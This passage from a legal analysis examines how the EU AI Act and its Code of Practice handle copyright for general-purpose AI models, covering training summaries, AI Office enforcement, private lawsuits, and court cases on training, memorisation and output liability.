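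This is a sensible answer to the problem of control. Suppose a provider licenses its model to a company that makes a chatbot for lawyers. The provider can train the model not to reproduce long passages from books in its training data, and it can forbid infringing uses in the contract, all without having to read the lawyers' conversations. The measure also covers only content from the training data, not outputs that happen to resemble other works.

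The Code does not specify which safeguards are adequate or how often a model may fail. Measure 1.4 leaves the provider to make the first judgment, which is easy when a chatbot reproduces a whole novel but not when it reproduces four lines of a song. Peukert has since drawn on the measure in his argument about liability for outputs.

### Information and complaints

COMMUNIA calls the Code a "missed opportunity" for transparency. Earlier drafts would have required providers to publish information about their copyright policies, but the final version only encourages them to publish a summary. The criticism is fair on this point, because a copyright owner who cannot see a policy will struggle to tell whether the provider follows it.

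The final version commits signatories to publish information about crawlers and opt-outs and to offer automatic notice of changes, so COMMUNIA goes too far in claiming that all commitments to public disclosure have gone. The March draft mentioned publishing this information only as an example of what a provider might do. In his Tokyo lecture, Peukert described the final commitment as "real-time, public transparency" about crawlers and compliance with opt-outs. Website owners need this information to write a robots.txt file, which has to address each crawler by name. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that signatories discussed the subject with the AI Office in July 2026.

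Copyright owners have a broader objection. Rettighedsalliancen's *EU transparency obligations for AI providers have come into force* says that the Danish rights group's lobbying helped to tighten some obligations, but that the final Code is still far from what effective copyright enforcement would need. The group shares the criticism of several of its members, including the Danish publishers' association. A partial reply is that the Code was never a means of enforcing copyright and leaves every existing claim intact, but this will not satisfy owners who cannot find out whether they have a claim.

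Measure 1.5 requires signatories to name a contact point and accept electronic complaints from copyright owners and their representatives. The March draft did not expressly require signatories to act on these complaints. The final version requires them to do so diligently and within a reasonable time, unless a complaint is manifestly unfounded or repeats one they have already answered.

This is a small but useful change for the individual author, whom Peukert had called "invisible" in this kind of regulation, because she can complain without joining a collecting society. But her complaint has to concern a breach of the Code, the company itself decides how to respond, and the measure does not entitle her to payment or to the removal of her work.

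### Signatories and everyone else

The Code's first list of signatories, in August 2025, had 26 names, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Kroet, 2025). By early 2026 there were 29, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, which also named Anthropic, Mistral AI and IBM among them. Meta, which had earlier called the Code too restrictive, according to TechInformed, had still not signed. No Chinese company was on the first list, although Alibaba had met Peukert to hear about the third draft.

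Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The European Commission (2025) therefore expects it to use "alternative adequate means" to show that it complies with the copyright duty.

According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, the Commission will concentrate on whether signatories keep their commitments. Other providers have to report their copyright measures to the AI Office and explain why these are sufficient. Peukert suggested in Tokyo that they could do this with a "gap analysis", which compares their measures with the Code's, so a company that refuses to sign may still go through the Code measure by measure. He also warned that these providers may receive more requests for information and access. They can depart from the Code, for instance by using a different method to detect opt-outs, but they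 have to persuade the AI Office that their method works.

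## The training summary, enforcement and copyright liability

A photographer who suspects that an AI company copied her pictures usually cannot check, because the company does not disclose its training data. In the Primer, Peukert held that the training summary required by Article 53(1)(d) should help copyright owners find out whether a provider had mined their works and, if necessary, sue. He also thought that a narrative account of the sources would be enough, without a list of every web address.

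Recital 107 supports both views. It presents the summary as a way to help copyright owners enforce their rights, and it suggests a list of the main data collections together with "a narrative explanation about other data sources used". These aims are hard to combine, because a narrative explanation such as "we collected text from news sites and blogs" doesn't tell the owner of a particular blog whether she has a claim.

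### What providers have to publish

The Commission's template of July 2025 requires more than a narrative summary. As Peukert explained in Tokyo, a provider must list the large public datasets it used, those that make up more than 3% of all the public datasets used for one type of content, such as text or images. It must also list the top 10% of the domains it crawled, by amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The provider also names its crawlers and the opt-out protocols they followed, and describes how it kept illegal content out of the training data, for example with blacklists or keywords.

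The company that crawled 1,000 websites from Virginia would therefore name 100 of them, or 50 if it is a small firm, assuming that each site has its own domain. It could describe the rest in general terms. The dispute over recital 106 does not affect this, because point (d) covers the content used for training, whichever country's copyright law governed the copying. If the company also used public text datasets totalling 10 terabytes, it would have to name every dataset larger than 300 gigabytes, but not, for example, a 200-gigabyte collection of novels.

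A large newspaper will probably appear on such a list, but the photographer probably won't, because her small portfolio site is likely to be among the 900 unnamed ones. If she sells through a big picture agency, the agency's domain may appear, but she cannot tell which of its pictures the provider collected. The list of datasets may help her more, because Common Crawl and LAION publish their data. Once a provider names one of them, she can search it for her own work. The template requires more than Peukert considered necessary in 2024, but it achieves the purpose he described mainly for owners of large websites.

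There is little evidence yet that published summaries have helped anyone to sue. In the main European cases, proof of use has come from other sources or has been missing. The music-generation company Suno admitted during a lawsuit in Munich that it had used the song "Forever Young" while developing its model, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report by the German music site laut.de. A Hungarian publisher, Like Company, could not show that Google had trained on its articles. These disputes began before the summary duty applied, so they illustrate the difficulty of proving use more than they test whether summaries help.

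The European Parliament proposed a stronger remedy in a 2026 resolution, which Peukert quoted in his Tokyo lecture. If a provider failed to give "complete transparency", courts would presume that it had used the protected works in question, and the provider would have to prove otherwise. The presumption would cover both training and the retrieval of content for a chatbot's answers. The resolution does not change the law.

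Such a presumption would help the photographer much more than the summary does, but its effect depends heavily on what "complete" means. The Virginia company could follow the template exactly and leave 900 websites unnamed. If that counted as incomplete, almost every provider would face the presumption, and the template would offer little protection. Otherwise, the presumption would not help the owners of those 900 sites. A provider with good crawl logs could rebut the presumption fairly easily for its own crawling, but less easily for datasets that others had collected. Parliament also suggested sector-wide collective licences, with a right for owners to opt out. These could pay authors without requiring each of them to prove use.

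### What the AI Office can do

The Commission could not enforce the two duties during their first year, because its powers over model providers only took effect on 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a piece in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists these powers. The AI Office can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), and require corrective measures (Article 93). Article 101 also allows fines.

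Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million could in theory lose three quarters of its yearly revenue, though proportionality makes that unlikely.

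Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a missing summary for one of these models is not yet a breach. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems to December 2027 and for others to August 2028, but it gave model providers no such extension. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists copyright policies and training summaries among the duties the AI Office would begin to enforce that August.

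The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. He was answering a journalist's question about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), so the warning concerned safety, not copyright. By early December no fine for breaching either copyright duty had become public. A recall over a thin training summary seems very unlikely. Providers are more likely to face a request for information, followed by an order to improve the summary.

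### Whether copyright owners can sue under the Act

Peukert's view that private parties can do little more than complain rests on Article 85 and recital 170. The Commission now has an online tool for such complaints. Companies that build on somebody else's model have a separate channel, where they can complain about the provider's copyright policy, among other things. The photographer can use the public tool, but a complaint doesn't oblige the AI Office to open a case, and it doesn't get her any compensation.

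The Kluwer Copyright Blog post on private lawsuits uses Germany as its example because German law offers two possible ways to sue. Under the Civil Code, a person can sue over the breach of a statute intended to protect people like them. Under unfair competition law, a competitor or certain associations can sue a company that breaks a rule intended to regulate market conduct.

A tort claim seems stronger when it is based on the training summary rather than the copyright policy. Recital 107 lists copyright owners among those the summary should help, which suggests that the legislature had their individual interests in mind. Recital 106 bases the policy duty on the need for fair competition between providers, so a competing provider that had paid for licences would have a better argument under unfair-competition law than a copyright owner would have in tort.

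Peukert describes the Act's duties as general, preventive and in the public interest. This counts against both routes, because a court that agrees may conclude that the duties do not protect particular people. A court might also worry that judges in different countries would second-guess the AI Office. But Article 85 expressly leaves other judicial remedies unaffected, so the right to complain does not by itself exclude a lawsuit. Peukert is probably right that the Act itself creates no private claim. National law might still supply one, and the German argument is plausible enough that a provider should not ignore it.

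Even a successful suit might achieve little. A court could order the provider to publish a proper summary, but to recover damages the photographer would have to show what loss its absence had caused her. A claim under copyright law is still more useful to most authors.

### Peukert's argument for a consistent reading

Peukert argued in 2026 that copyright law should be read consistently with the AI Act, drawing on the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which requires the Union's policies to be consistent with each other. He also cited the Court of Justice's practice of interpreting different EU laws in line with each other, and its December 2025 judgment in *Commission v Poland*, where it stressed the unity and consistency of the EU legal order. The argument is stronger than usual here because the AI Act expressly refers to copyright law.

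Peukert concludes in his Kraków slides that a provider may place a model on the EU market if it trained the model in accordance with Article 4 of the copyright directive and has taken appropriate and proportionate measures to protect copyright. This holds only if training can count as text and data mining, the finished model is not itself an infringing copy of the works used to train it, and a provider is liable for infringing outputs only when its preventive measures were inadequate.

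Peukert acknowledges the objection that the two laws are separate, but there is also a problem of circularity. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to comply with copyright law, so what the Act requires depends on what copyright law requires. If the Act is then used to interpret copyright law, each depends on the other. A duty of consistency also doesn't determine which law should be adjusted to fit the other. A court could read the AI Act in light of a strict copyright law instead of softening copyright law to fit the Act. Peukert's argument is therefore strongest where the copyright directives are unclear and the AI Act is clear.

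#### Training as text and data mining

The AI Act is fairly definite about training, since recital 105 describes mining as a technique that developers may use extensively to retrieve and analyse training content. But urheber.info finds it hardly conceivable that the lawmakers of 2024 clearly intended to widen a 2019 exception. It also argues that training generative AI would fail the three-step test, an international rule that limits exceptions to special cases that neither conflict with the normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably harm its owner.

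The first generative AI case before the Court of Justice raises this question. Like Company, which runs several Hungarian web portals, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its articles. A court in Budapest referred four questions in April 2025, and the Court of Justice held a hearing on 10 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave his opinion on 3 November. The judges often follow an Advocate General's independent advice but do not have to.

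Szpunar concluded that the mining exception generally permits training on protected works, as the CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises. He also found that the three-step test does not call for a different reading. This is the best support so far for Peukert's view of training. For opt-outs, Peukert accepts only technical protocols that crawlers can read, but Szpunar thinks a sentence in a website's terms may be enough if current crawlers reliably understand it, according to Cornelißen's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026). Szpunar also suggested that owners use the training summary to check whether a provider respected their opt-outs, but it seems unlikely to help those outside the top 10% of domains.

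The judgment may not settle the matter. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advised the Court to declare both questions about training inadmissible, because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication. If the judges follow this advice in full, they will not rule on training. Szpunar answered the questions anyway, but warned that some of his views on these hypothetical matters are provisional.

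In July 2026, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely against Suno in a case brought by GEMA, the German collecting society for music. The court barred Suno from copying certain songs or using them for training without permission, and ordered it to disclose information about its profits. The judgment is not final, and a ruling against one company does not necessarily mean that training falls outside the exception, since the company may have failed to meet the conditions of Article 4.

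#### Whether a model is a copy

GEMA had already won a case against OpenAI in the same court in November 2025, over the lyrics of nine songs that ChatGPT could reproduce. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and its parameters determine how likely each next token is. For the memorised lyrics, these probabilities were "often close to 100%", according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*.

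If software picks each token at random according to its probability, and the right token always has a 90% chance, a 100-token passage comes out word for word about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99.9%, it comes out word for word in about nine attempts out of ten. With probabilities that high, the model can in practice be used to retrieve the lyrics.

The court held that the lyrics therefore remained in the model as a reproduction. It found that the mining exception did not cover this, because memorising a text does not serve any further analysis. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the court saw no need to refer the question to the Court of Justice because it thought the exception clearly did not apply. The Swiss law firm MME (2026) reports that OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025. The appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026.

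The High Court in London took the opposite view in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, finding that an image-generating model was not an infringing copy. Getty then took the case to the Court of Appeal, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The ruling supports Peukert, who also denies that a model stores its training data, but a British judgment does not bind courts in the EU.

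Peukert tries to settle the issue with the AI Act. He argues that because the training summary may include unlicensed sources, the Act must allow providers to sell models trained on them, which would make little sense if every such model were an infringing copy. That is true, but the Munich court's reasoning covers works that a model has memorised, not everything in its training data. A provider could train on unlicensed content under Article 4, limit memorisation, and comply with both laws. The AI Act doesn't conflict with the Munich ruling on this point, so there is little for a consistent interpretation to resolve. The EU's 2001 copyright directive also favours the court, since it covers reproduction "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part".

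The answer matters most when a model is trained abroad, because German copyright law may then apply to the model itself only if the model contains copies. If Peukert is right, the photographer has to wait until her picture appears in an output.

#### Liability for outputs

The Munich court held OpenAI directly liable for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. Peukert would excuse a provider with adequate safeguards, based on the Code of Practice's measure on outputs. The Code is a weak basis for this because it does not change copyright law. The law can also require precautions and still impose strict liability for harm that occurs despite them, as it does for many dangerous products.

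Szpunar's opinion supports Peukert better, although it concerns a different kind of output. Gemini retrieves current web pages and uses them to write its answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Szpunar considers that press publishers have no monopoly on the facts they report. In his view, a relevant reproduction occurs if the chatbot gained access unlawfully, for instance by bypassing a paywall, or if the answer reuses an article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original.

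The chatbot's provider is then responsible if such uses are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken suitable measures to counter them credibly and effectively. The second condition is close to Peukert's test, but the first is stricter, because good safeguards would not excuse a company whose service depends on repeating other people's articles. A provider whose model occasionally reproduces a song despite careful filtering might escape liability under this approach. But Szpunar was dealing with the press publishers' right and with live retrieval, so the appeal court in Munich could accept his reasoning and still hold OpenAI fully liable for lyrics that its model had memorised in training.
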